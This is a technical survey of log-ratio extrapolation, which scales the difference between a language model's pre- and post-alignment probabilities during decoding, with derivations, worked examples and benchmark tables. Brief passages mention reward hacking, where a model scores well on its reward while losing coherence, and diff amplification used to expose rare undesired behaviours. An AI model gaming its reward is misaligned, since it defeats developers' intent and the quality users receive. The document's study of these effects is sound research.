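# Extrapolating alignment log-ratios beyond the tuned model: gains, failures and ways to keep the text stable

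## Background: the difference between a model before and after alignment

Log-ratio extrapolation generates text from a language model in a way that exaggerates the effect of its alignment training. It uses two versions of the model, one from before the training and one from after. For each possible next token, it multiplies the difference between the two versions' log-probabilities by a coefficient, λ, and adds the result to the older version's log-probability. A λ of 0 gives the older version's output, a λ of 1 gives the newer version's, and a λ above 1 amplifies the changes made by training. Researchers have used values above 1 to get better-rated answers without further training, to expose rare bad behaviour before a model's release, and to build targets for another round of training.

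### From logits to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a context (the prompt plus any text generated so far), it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all of them. Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit is a log-probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, and papers in this field often use the two interchangeably.

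To write text, a program picks one token, appends it to the context and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) says that practitioners usually prefer greedy decoding for reasoning problems, where one unlucky draw can spoil a solution, and sampling for open-ended writing, where the most likely strings tend to be short and uninteresting. The choice affects any experiment with λ, because under greedy decoding a larger λ changes the next token only if a different token becomes the most probable, while under sampling any shift in the probabilities can change which token is drawn.

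### What alignment training optimises

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model. Developers usually tune it first on demonstrations of good responses (supervised fine-tuning), and then on comparisons in which people mark the better of two responses. The *reference model* is the model before a given alignment step, and the *tuned model* is the model after it. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares the two versions of Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. In response to a question about making a fake credit card, the reference model listed steps, while the tuned model strongly advised against it, citing the legal and financial consequences.

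Preference training pursues two aims that pull against each other. One is a high reward, r(x, y), a number for how good response y is as an answer to prompt x. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate model on the human comparisons to supply this number. The other aim is to stay near the reference model, so that the tuned model keeps the fluency and knowledge it already had. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over responses that the tuned model generates, of the log of their probability under the tuned model minus the log of their probability under the reference model. Training then looks for the model that maximises

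average reward − β × KL(tuned ‖ reference)

where β, the KL strength, sets the price of moving away. With β too high, the tuned model hardly differs from the reference. With β too low it may fall into reward hacking, in which the model scores well on the reward and loses coherence or wanders off the topic. Liu and colleagues recall an earlier experiment on summarisation in which human labellers rated models at growing KL distances from their starting point. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, because the models had begun to overfit the reward.

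The maximisation problem has an exact solution. Take the probability of each response under the reference model, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescale:

tuned(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes their probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute this sum, so real training only approximates the solution.

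### The log-ratio as an implicit reward

For a token in a given context, the log-ratio is

log-ratio = log P(token, tuned model) − log P(token, reference model)

Suppose the reference model opens its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" 60% of the time and with "I" (as in "I can't help") 20% of the time, and training changes these figures to 15% and 60%. The log-ratio of "Sure" is log(0.15/0.60), about −1.39, and that of "I" is log(0.60/0.20), about 1.10. An irrelevant token whose probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.0004 has a log-ratio of log 4, about 1.39, which is higher than that of "I" because the log-ratio measures proportional change, regardless of how probable the token was before training. The log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens.

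The exact solution above explains why researchers treat this quantity as a kind of reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log-ratio of response y = r(x, y) / β − log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so for two responses to the same prompt, the difference in log-ratio equals the difference in reward divided by β. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF, uses this equation to train the model without a separate reward model. It trains the model to have a higher log-ratio for the preferred response in each pair than for the rejected one. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2025) describes the model DPO produces as a by-product of training a reward model.

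*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) named the log-ratio the "implicit reward" and extended the idea to models trained without a reward. Any tuned model is exactly the best solution for a reward equal to β times the log-ratio between it and its reference model. This identity holds whether the training was good or bad, so the implicit reward reflects whatever the training favoured, including side effects of the data that the developers never wanted.

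The implicit reward and the tuned model's own probabilities can rank two responses differently. Suppose the reference model makes response A fifty times as likely as response B, and the reward favours B enough to raise its odds against A tenfold. Even after ideal training, A remains five times as likely as B. Berdoz and colleagues describe this as a bias that the tuned model inherits from its reference, and it is the main theoretical reason for weighting the log-ratio more heavily than training did. But much of what the tuned model inherits is useful. They also note that tokens essential to grammar may have high probabilities under both models, which leaves their log-ratio close to zero, so a decoder that used the log-ratio alone would pass them over. Most practical methods therefore add a plausibility constraint, which discards tokens that are very unlikely under the model before applying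 the log-ratio.

The equation above applies to complete responses, but a decoder chooses one token at a time, so applying it to single tokens takes some interpretation. Berdoz and colleagues treat the token's log-ratio as an approximate advantage, a reinforcement-learning term for how much better one action is than the average alternative at that point. Lu, Wen and colleagues (2024) interpret it in much the same way in *Transferable Post-training via Inverse Value Learning*, and also train a separate network to predict the change in logits directly. When they used a single linear layer for this network, the combined model picked up an assistant's conversational manner but failed to apply the knowledge the tasks required. Training evidently adds more to the logits than a uniform shift in tone.

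### Where the two sets of probabilities come from

The most direct set-up runs a tuned model beside its own reference. Decoding-time realignment does this, which requires twice the memory and decoding time of a single model. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, also runs both models, and amplifies the difference between them to find out what else a training run has taught a model. *RISE* (Li, Yavuz and Joty, 2026) takes both versions from a single run of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The current checkpoint is the tuned model, an earlier one is the reference, and the extrapolated mixture becomes a teacher for the next round of training. The log-ratio in *RISE* therefore covers only a recent stretch of training, whereas a comparison of a chat model with its base covers all the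 training since the base model.

A second family of methods moves the log-ratio from a small pair of models to a larger one. The decoder starts from the logits of a large base model and adds the difference between a small tuned model and the same small model before tuning:

large base + λ × (small tuned − small untuned)

Mitchell and colleagues use the term emulated fine-tuning for adding the difference between a small tuned model's scores and those of its base version to the scores of a large base model. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) call this proxy-tuning in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. In an example from the emulation paper, the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model favors a place as the answer but lacks the information to pick the right one. The large base model has the facts but may reply with a year. Adding the small pair's difference to the large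 model's scores yields the correct city.

With a small pair, the ordinary setting is λ = 1, which imitates a large tuned model that may never have existed. Only values above 1 count as extrapolation. Liu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter pair to close 88% of the gap between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and its official chat version, averaged over five evaluations. The remaining gap varies widely by task. On grade-school mathematics problems, the base model scored 9.6%, the proxy-tuned model 32.0% and the official chat model 51.8%. Some error therefore comes from the transfer itself, before any extrapolation, so a poor result at a higher λ may not be due to the coefficient alone.

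*Logit Grafting* (ICML 2026) reports that adding the small pair's difference changes only 4–13% of generated tokens, mostly where the model was undecided. In the proxy-tuning experiments on mathematics, the probability of the chosen token rose by an average of 0.131 on the left-hand side of an equation, where the model has to set up the reasoning, and by 0.056 on the right-hand side, where only one answer is correct. Early versions of the technique required the models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes that requirement by combining predictions over bytes, and its experiments steer Llama 3.1 8B with a 1-billion-parameter pair from the unrelated OLMo 2 family.

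The comparison can also use one model under two prompts. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, borrow this technique from image generation. They run the same model with and without the user's prompt, treat the run without it as the reference, and scale the difference. The reference can also be a "negative prompt" that describes what the text should avoid. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) uses the technique together with a plausibility constraint. The two runs do not differ in alignment training, so the results are direct evidence about the arithmetic of extrapolation but only indirect evidence about amplifying an alignment step.

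The same caution applies to contrastive decoding, a closely related method that compares a strong "expert" model with a weak "amateur". O'Brien and Lewis use two untuned Llama models, with 65 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, so the log-ratio between them reflects their difference in size.

### One scale for λ

Papers write the coefficient in different ways, and equal numbers can mean quite different things. The table converts them to λ.

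| Method | How the source combines the two sides | λ | Setting for λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding-time realignment, Liu and colleagues | λ × tuned + (1 − λ) × reference | λ | λ = 1 |
| Model diff amplification, Goodfire | after + α × (after − before) | 1 + α | α = 0 |
| RISE, Li and colleagues | earlier + β × (current − earlier); this β is not a KL strength | the paper's β | β = 1 |
| Contrastive decoding, O'Brien and Lewis | (1 + b) × expert − b × amateur | 1 + b | b = 0 |
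| Proxy-tuning, Liu and colleagues | large base + α × (small tuned − small untuned) | α | α = 1 |
| Classifier-free guidance, Sanchez and colleagues | unprompted + γ × (prompted − unprompted) | γ | γ = 1 |

Goodfire's amplification factors of 0.3, 1 and 20 therefore correspond to λ values of 1.3, 2 and 21, and the b of 0.5 that O'Brien and Lewis use for most of their experiments corresponds to a λ of 1.5. A Goodfire factor of 1 doubles the log-ratio, whereas a proxy-tuning coefficient of 1 involves no extrapolation.

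Two methods score plausible tokens by the log-ratio alone, which corresponds to the limit of a very large λ. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) introduced the expert and the amateur and uses the log-ratio between them, while alignment-aware decoding uses a DPO model and its reference. In this limit, the reference model's probabilities affect the score only through the log-ratio, and only the plausibility constraint keeps odd tokens out.

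### Win rates and judges

Many of the reported gains are win rates, the share of paired comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's response to another's. A rate of 50% means parity, and a win rate is hard to interpret unless the opponent is named. In a blind test by Sanchez and colleagues, human raters preferred the guided version of GPT4All, an open chat assistant, to the ordinary one 75% of the time. More often the judge is another language model, which is cheaper. Mitchell and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of human raters and asked it how likely a critical user would be to find a response satisfactory. They also ran a human evaluation to validate GPT-4's fact-checking.

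Reward models provide another automatic measure by scoring each response, but average reward and win rate need not rise together. In one comparison by Berdoz and colleagues, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters, alignment-aware decoding had an average reward of 2.33, against 1.99 for emulated fine-tuning, but won only 52% of the pairings. Any automatic judge is also biased in some way. If it gives higher scores to long or emphatic answers, a decoding method that makes answers longer or more emphatic will win more often, whether or not those answers are more useful.

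## What a coefficient above one computes

If the tuned model exactly solves its training problem, a coefficient λ above 1 gives the model that the same training would have produced with a weaker KL penalty. Liu and colleagues, who introduced decoding-time realignment, prove this for whole responses. They then apply the result one token at a time, an approximation whose error tends to grow with λ.

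### The same reward with a weaker penalty

For any candidate model q, the training objective (average reward minus β × KL) equals

β × log Z(x) − β × KL(q ‖ optimum)

where the optimum is the reference distribution reweighted by exp(r/β). *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the short proof. Nothing in the first term depends on q, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so no other model does as well as the optimum.

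Now suppose that a developer repeats the training with the same reward but a KL strength of β/λ. The solution becomes

retrained(y | x) ∝ reference(y | x) × exp( λ × r(x, y) / β )

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all responses gives the probabilities. The exponential here is exp(r/β) raised to the power λ, and exp(r/β) is Z(x) times the ratio of the original tuned model's probability to the reference model's. Substituting that gives

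retrained(y | x) ∝ reference(y | x) × [ tuned(y | x) / reference(y | x) ]^λ

The leftover factor, Z(x) to the power λ, is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the division. The reward also drops out, so two existing models are enough to compute what a third training run would have produced. With a β of 0.1, a λ of 2 corresponds to a KL penalty strength of 0.05, and a λ of 10 to 0.01. A λ of 0 corresponds to an infinitely strong penalty. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) reaches the same formula with the same λ.

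Collecting the powers turns the right-hand side into tuned^λ × reference^(1 − λ). For λ between 0 and 1, this is a weighted geometric average, which lies between the two models' probabilities for the response. Above 1, the exponent on the reference becomes negative, so the formula divides by a power of the reference probability. If the reference model assigns the response a probability near zero, the denominator can be very small. The same algebra works for several tuned models with different rewards. Liu and colleagues raise each tuned model's probability to its own coefficient and give the reference an exponent of 1 minus the sum of the coefficients.

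All of this assumes that the tuned model is the exact optimum for its reward at strength β, which real training only approximates. But any tuned model is optimal for its own implicit reward, so the formula still gives the optimum at strength β/λ for some reward. How close that reward is to the one the developers intended depends on how well the training went. *Logit Grafting* proves a similar result for adding a log-ratio from a small pair of models to a larger model. The combination is the unique optimum of a KL-penalised objective, with the larger model as the starting point.

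### The rule in logits

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so Liu and colleagues apply the formula to the next token instead:

P(token) = reference(token) × [ tuned(token) / reference(token) ]^λ / Z

Both models' probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far. Z is now the sum of the numerator over the vocabulary at a single position, so it is easy to compute, unlike Z(x), which sums over whole responses.

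The logarithm of the numerator is λ × log tuned + (1 − λ) × log reference. Since the softmax ignores a constant that all tokens share, logits can replace the log-probabilities, which leaves

next-token probabilities = softmax( λ × tuned logits + (1 − λ) × reference logits )

At λ = 2, the decoder doubles the tuned logits and subtracts the reference logits.

This rule is exact for a single position and becomes an approximation only when one token follows another. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows this by finding, for a fixed context, the next-token distribution with the highest average log-ratio within a set KL distance of the starting model. That distribution is a mixture of this form, with a coefficient that depends on the distance allowed.

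### Four tokens at rising values of λ

A vocabulary of four tokens, A, B, C and D, can illustrate the rule. Each token is a complete response, so the token rule and the whole-response formula are the same. The reference model assigns most of the probability to A and B, and only one in ten thousand to D. Training raises the probability of A, lowers those of B and C, and raises that of D tenfold, to one in a thousand.

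| Token | Reference (λ = 0) | Tuned (λ = 1) | Ratio | λ = 2 | λ = 3 | λ = 4 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.0999 | 0.049 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| D | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.009 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | | 1.17 | 1.58 | 2.99 | 12.73 |

At λ = 2, the numerator for A is 0.50 × 1.4², or 0.98. The others are about 0.156 for B, 0.024 for C and 0.01 for D. Dividing each by their sum, 1.17, gives the probabilities in the table. The result looks like the effect of more of the same training: A has risen from 0.70 to 0.84, and B has lost almost half its share. D is still below 1%, but the decoder now samples it about once in 117 draws, up from once in 1,000 under the tuned model.

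Raising λ to 3 barely increases A's probability, while D's reaches 1 in 16. A's probability peaks at about 0.875 near λ = 2.7 and then falls, even though training increased it. As λ grows, a token gains probability only while its log-ratio is above the average for all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A's log-ratio is 0.34 and D's is 2.30, so once D has a few percent of the probability, the average rises above 0.34 and A's probability starts to fall.

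Under greedy decoding, none of this would be visible until λ passed about 4.3. The decoder would output A up to that point and D at every larger λ. Someone who checked only λ = 2 and λ = 4 would see identical text and might conclude that the coefficient was harmless.

### Why the largest ratio wins

The odds of D against A show where the switch comes from:

P(D) / P(A) = (0.0001 / 0.50) × (10 / 1.4)^λ

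The first factor is A's head start, 5,000 to 1, and it never changes. The second multiplies D's odds by about 7.1 for every unit of λ. D catches up when the second factor reaches 5,000, which happens at λ ≈ 4.33. For any two tokens in which the less likely one has the higher ratio, the crossing point is

λ = log( reference(A) / reference(D) ) / ( log-ratio of D − log-ratio of A )

The starting probabilities enter this formula only through a logarithm, so even a huge head start delays the overtaking only a little. If the reference model had given D a probability of one in a million, a hundred times lower than before, and training had again raised it tenfold, D would still overtake A at a λ of about 6.7. As λ grows, the token with the largest ratio eventually takes almost all the probability, however rare it was at the start, unless its probability was exactly zero. A softmax never gives an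 exact zero, apart from rounding in the computer. Removing D before the calculation would make A the most probable token at every λ above 1.

The same limit follows from the KL penalty. As λ grows, β/λ shrinks towards zero, and a model with no penalty should always give the response with the highest reward. If the tuned model really is the exact optimum, D's reward is higher than A's by β × (2.30 − 0.34), or about 2β, and D is the right choice under a weak enough penalty. But D's tenfold rise may be an accident of training that moved less than a thousandth of the total probability. The formula treats an accidental rise the same way as one caused by reward, and a real vocabulary has many tokens as rare as D.

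### What the token rule leaves out

Z is the average, under the reference model, of the ratio raised to the power λ. At λ = 1, this is the sum of the tuned probabilities, which is 1. A power above 1 increases the large ratios by more than it reduces the small ones, so Z rises above 1 unless the two models assign the same probability to every token.

The logarithm of Z equals λ − 1 times the Rényi divergence of order λ between the tuned and reference distributions. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues, 2025) defines this divergence, which becomes the KL divergence at order 1. Z is therefore large at positions where the two models differ a lot, and the largest ratios dominate it as λ increases. In the four-token example, Z rises from 1.17 at λ = 2 to 12.73 at λ = 5, and token D contributes 10 of the 12.73.

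Dividing by Z is harmless when a response is one token long. In a longer response, the decoder divides at every position, while the whole-response formula divides only once, at the end. Its probability for a response of n tokens is therefore

decoded(y | x) ∝ retrained(y | x) / ( Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ )

Z₁ is the same for every response, but later Z values depend on the preceding tokens. The decoder gives less probability than the target does to openings that lead to positions where the two models differ most.

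Suppose that each of the four tokens opens a two-token response. After A, C and D, the two models give the second token the same probabilities. After B, the reference model splits evenly between two continuations, and the tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. At λ = 2 this position has a Z of 1.64, and the whole-response formula multiplies B's numerator by it. B's share should then be 0.20, but the token rule still gives 0.13 because it uses only the first token's probabilities. At λ = 3 B's share should be 0.16, and the token rule gives 0.06. B is a poor opening on average, but it has one good continuation, which a model under a weaker KL penalty would choose more reliably, so B is a better opening than its log-ratio alone would indicate.

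*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) gives the exact next-token rule for a whole-response optimum. The rule adds to each token's reference logit the logarithm of a sum over every possible continuation after that token. A single run of a model doesn't provide this sum. The tuned model's log-ratios contain information about later tokens, but only for the KL strength β used in training. According to *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026), each token's log-ratio at the exact optimum is the value of continuing after the token minus the value of the position before it, all divided by β. Both values depend on β, so retraining with β/λ would change them. Multiplying each token's log-ratio by λ instead keeps the old values and scales their difference.

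In the simpler case where the reference gives every token the same probability, the token rule reduces to lowering the temperature, which makes next-token probabilities less even by raising them to a power above one. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that this differs from raising the probabilities of whole responses to that power. The whole-response version favours tokens that have a single strong continuation, while under the temperature version many weak continuations can count as much as one strong one. In a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), with a power of 2, an opening that leads to uncertain continuations gets a probability of 0.308 from the token rule and 0.213 from the whole-response version. As in the case of B, the token rule favours the opening too much because the uncertain position is close to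 the flat reference and so has a relatively low Z.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also compared the two methods on a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Lowering the temperature did not improve its score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, but training it towards the whole-response version raised the score by 4.4 points. The comparison used only one model's own probabilities, not an alignment log-ratio, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

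Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, found a much larger discrepancy when they multiplied the probabilities of GPT-2, a small older model, under two prompts, one beginning "My favorite physicist is" and the other "My favorite author is". They scored 200 completions by the token-by-token product and by the product of whole-string probabilities, then compared both sets of scores with those from a third prompt that asked for a physicist and author at once. The correlation with the third prompt's scores was 0.958 for the whole-string product and 0.090 for the token-by-token product. The token-by-token product scored "a great guy" too high and "Carl Sagan" too low, since a word such as "a" is a likely next token under either prompt. Both prompts have positive weights, so this is not extrapolation, but the experiment isolates the effect of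 dividing at every step.

Image generators that use classifier-free guidance have the same problem, but with denoising steps instead of tokens. Moufad and colleagues prove that the usual stepwise rule omits a term equal to λ − 1 times the gradient of a Rényi divergence. This term would push samples towards regions where the guided and unguided models differ most. Without it, the samples in their one-dimensional example collapse onto a single peak. The term shrinks as the noise disappears, so omitting it matters mostly in the early steps. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) also treats as settled that guidance does not sample from its target distribution.

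*DeRaDiff* (2026) applies decoding-time realignment to image models and restricts its main theorem to λ between 0 and 1. Above 1, combining the two models' Gaussian distributions at a denoising step may not give a valid Gaussian. The token rule, however, gives valid probabilities at any λ because the softmax sums over a finite vocabulary, so a λ that is too high causes no error in the calculation.

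### Putting the missing factors back

Sequential Monte Carlo can correct the token rule, though it takes more computation. The program writes several candidate responses in parallel and gives each a weight. At every position, it multiplies each weight by Z, the normaliser that the token rule divided out. When the weights become too uneven, it discards low-weight candidates and copies high-weight ones. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues prove for the flat-reference case that the token rule is the best way to propose the next token if the proposal may use only the text so far. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses the same kind of correction, and Chan and colleagues' version converges on the whole-string distribution as the number of candidates grows.

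With an alignment log-ratio at a high λ, matching the target exactly could make the text worse. Suppose one prefix leads to the four-token position above and another leads to a position where the models agree. At λ = 5, the whole-response formula favours the first prefix by a factor of almost 13, mainly because D is available there. If D is an accident of training, this formula makes the response more likely to head towards it from several tokens away, whereas the token rule favours D only once the response has reached that position.

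### Comparing decoded and retrained models

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation by training the models it is supposed to imitate. In a toy summarisation task, they assigned a reward of 0 to summaries with a length between 40 and 50, and −1 to all others. Models retrained with different KL strengths and models adjusted at decoding time received comparable rewards and produced similar spreads of lengths.

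Their harder test used summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a model with a β of 0.1, decoded from it with λ values from 0.5 to 10, and retrained separate models at the corresponding KL strengths, from 0.2 down to 0.01. One measure was pairwise accuracy, which is how often a model gives the summary people preferred in a pair the higher log-probability per token. The decoded and retrained models were close at small λ, but the gap widened as λ grew. Liu and colleagues say they expected this because the token rule stops being a good approximation in the extrapolation range.

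Pairwise accuracy is well suited to detecting the missing factors, because the token rule subtracts log Z at every position when it computes a fixed text's log-probability, and the total subtracted can differ considerably between two summaries of the same post. We cannot tell from this test how much of the gap comes from those subtractions. The original and retrained models are both imperfect solutions of their training problems, so some gap would probably appear even with an exact whole-response sampler. Pairwise accuracy is also measured on texts that neither model would necessarily write. When Liu and colleagues had another language model judge summaries generated by the two sets of models, the results stayed close even above λ = 1.

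## Gains from decoding with a coefficient above one

Raising λ above 1 can produce better answers than the tuned model, mostly when the model's training stopped before its best point. The gain varies with the model and the benchmark, and a λ whose answers win more comparisons on open-ended requests often lowers accuracy in mathematics.

### Two summarisers with the same KL strength

In 2024, Liu and colleagues measured the effect on the Reddit summarisation task described above. They used T5-Large, an older text-generation model from Google, for both the summariser and its reward model. They trained the summariser by policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and generated summaries of 1,000 test posts at six λ values between 0.5 and 10. PaLM 2 Large, a much more capable model, chose the better summary in each pair. They swapped the order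 at random to cancel any preference for whichever summary came first.

Some λ values above 1 outperformed the tuned model, a stronger baseline than the reference. Models retrained with the matching, weaker KL penalties also outperformed it, so the gain did not depend on mixing logits at decoding time. Liu and colleagues infer that the original summariser's β of 0.1 may have over-regularised it, keeping it too close to the reference.

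This explanation follows from the equivalence between decoding at λ and retraining at β/λ. If a developer trained at β and the best KL strength was really β*, the best coefficient should be about

λ = β / β*

If a summariser was trained at 0.1 but the best setting was 0.05, it would do best at λ = 2, and much higher values would overshoot. If the best setting was 0.2, the best λ would be 0.5, and any value above 1 would make the summaries worse.

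Liu and colleagues found a case of this second kind when they trained another summariser with DPO, also at a β of 0.1. λ values below 1 gave better summaries, so the model was under-regularised, even though the same β had been too strong for the other training method. This may be partly because the rewards from DPO and from a separate reward model can differ in scale. The optimum depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so doubling the scale of the reward has the same effect as halving β. A developer therefore can't work out the best λ from β alone and has to test several values.

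A higher reward does not guarantee better text either. In the toy task that rewarded only the length of a summary, the outputs' win rate against the reference model's, with PaLM 2 as the judge, fell as λ rose. The same happened with the retrained models, so the cause was the reward rather than the approximation. A model can earn this reward by copying the source and cutting it off at the right length.

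Liu and colleagues also applied the method to a version of PaLM 2 that they had trained to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. In their example, on student debt, the text at λ = 0.011 included an extra claim about low-income borrowers. At λ = 2 the text kept to the arguments supplied, and at λ = 5 it copied them word for word and began to lose coherence. The example shows the direction of the change, but not that λ = 2 was better than λ = 1.

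### A chat model already near its best

Zephyr-7B, the chat model from the fake-credit-card example, gained nothing from extrapolation. Its developers trained it with DPO at a β of 0.1. Liu and colleagues decoded from it at λ values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2 and evaluated the answers on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions in eight subject areas. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10. The tuned model (λ = 1) had about the best score, and the score at λ = 0.5 was nearly as high.

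That second observation suggested retraining Zephyr with a stronger penalty. At a β of 0.2, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, its average MT-Bench score was 7.23, against 7.37 for the original. The difference in mathematics was much larger:

| Zephyr-7B version | GSM8K (mathematics) | TruthfulQA | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 36.47 | 43.58 | 59.78 |
| Tuned, β = 0.1 | 12.74 | 57.45 | 59.23 |
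| Retrained, β = 0.2 | 30.02 | 54.72 | 61.55 |

GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions. Preference training had reduced Zephyr's accuracy on GSM8K by about two thirds, and the stronger penalty recovered nearly three quarters of the loss. MT-Bench scores alone gave little reason to change λ in either direction.

### Larger gains on chat models in 2025

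*Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, which supplied the earlier derivation of the λ formula, also tested extrapolation on four more recent models. Zhu and colleagues built both sides of the log-ratio into a single network. They inserted a copy of its first layer, which initially had no effect, and trained only this copy with DPO. At decoding time, the input passes through both the trained copy and the original first layer, and λ combines the two sets of logits.

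They used greedy decoding, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the answers. The table gives win rates in percent on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and on AlpacaEval 2, whose length-controlled version adjusts for answer length.

| Model | Benchmark | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Arena-Hard | 6.9 | 11.0 | 17.3 | 21.8 |
| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 7.28 | 11.53 | 12.71 | 12.01 |
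| Llama 3.1 8B | Arena-Hard | 14.0 | 24.4 | 29.8 | 34.3 |
| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 12.19 | 20.45 | 21.99 | 20.90 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Arena-Hard | 7.0 | 14.8 | 16.3 | 15.3 |
| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 4.75 | 9.13 | 8.64 | 7.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Arena-Hard | 30.5 | 45.1 | 50.8 | 50.3 |
| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 14.19 | 25.74 | 30.69 | 30.99 |

On Arena-Hard, both Llama models did best at λ = 2, the highest value tested, so their best value may be higher. The Qwen models peaked at 1.5. On the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate, the Llama models gained much less and peaked at 1.5, and the smallest Qwen model did best without extrapolation. For Llama 3.1 8B, raising λ from 1 to 2 added 3.2 points to the ordinary win rate but only 0.45 to the length-controlled one, so judges' preference for long answers probably explains some of the improvement.

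A follow-up by some of the same researchers used two separate models instead of an added layer. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) fully tuned the same four base models with DPO and decoded at λ = 2, with the supervised fine-tuned version as the reference.

| Model | Arena-Hard, λ = 1 | Arena-Hard, λ = 2 | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, λ = 1 | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, λ = 2 |
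|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.6 | 19.8 | 11.44 | 4.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.2 | 36.3 | 20.16 | 28.63 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 15.6 | 9.9 | 8.38 | 4.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.5 | 58.0 | 25.20 | 36.53 |

The two larger models gained on both benchmarks, and gains of 8 to 11 points remained after length control, so longer answers cannot account for the whole effect. They also improved on both turns of MT-Bench. The results for the two small models are harder to interpret. Their AlpacaEval 2 scores at λ = 2 are identical to two decimal places, both with and without length control, which may be a copying error. On Arena-Hard, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 8.2 points and the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 5.7. Both scored lower on MT-Bench, where the 3-billion-parameter model's second-turn score fell from 6.51 to 5.30, slightly below the reference model's 5.53. The comparison included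 no other λ above 1, so a smaller value might have suited the small models better.

### When a weaker penalty does not explain the gain

These 2025 gains are difficult to explain by an overly strong KL penalty alone. The researchers had searched for a good β before they raised λ, and for full DPO on Qwen2.5 7B they had settled on 0.01. Decoding at λ = 2 should therefore imitate training at 0.005. The follow-up also reports a model trained at that strength:

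| Qwen2.5 7B, full DPO | Arena-Hard | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.01, λ = 1 | 45.5 | 25.20 |
| Retrained at β = 0.005, λ = 1 | 46.7 | 26.94 |
| β = 0.01, λ = 2 | 58.0 | 36.53 |

Retraining added 1.2 points on Arena-Hard, while decoding at λ = 2 added 12.5. If the penalty had been the only obstacle, the two gains should have been close, as they were for the policy-gradient summariser.

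A likely reason is that the equivalence holds for exact optima, and a short training run may stop well before reaching one. Each of these runs made only one pass through the preference data, with a small learning rate. Lowering β moves the optimum further from the reference but doesn't add training steps to reach it. Decoding at λ = 2 doubles whatever log-ratio the run achieved, without further training. On this account, the tuned model had moved in the right direction but not far enough.

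Larger training steps did not have the same effect. With a learning rate ten times higher, the Arena-Hard score was 31.0 at a β of 0.01 and only 9.7 at 0.005, where the MT-Bench score also fell to 4.56. These failures make it plausible that extrapolation avoided an optimisation problem, though they don't prove it. The token-by-token rule also differs from a retrained model for the reasons given in the previous section, and that difference may have raised the judge's scores.

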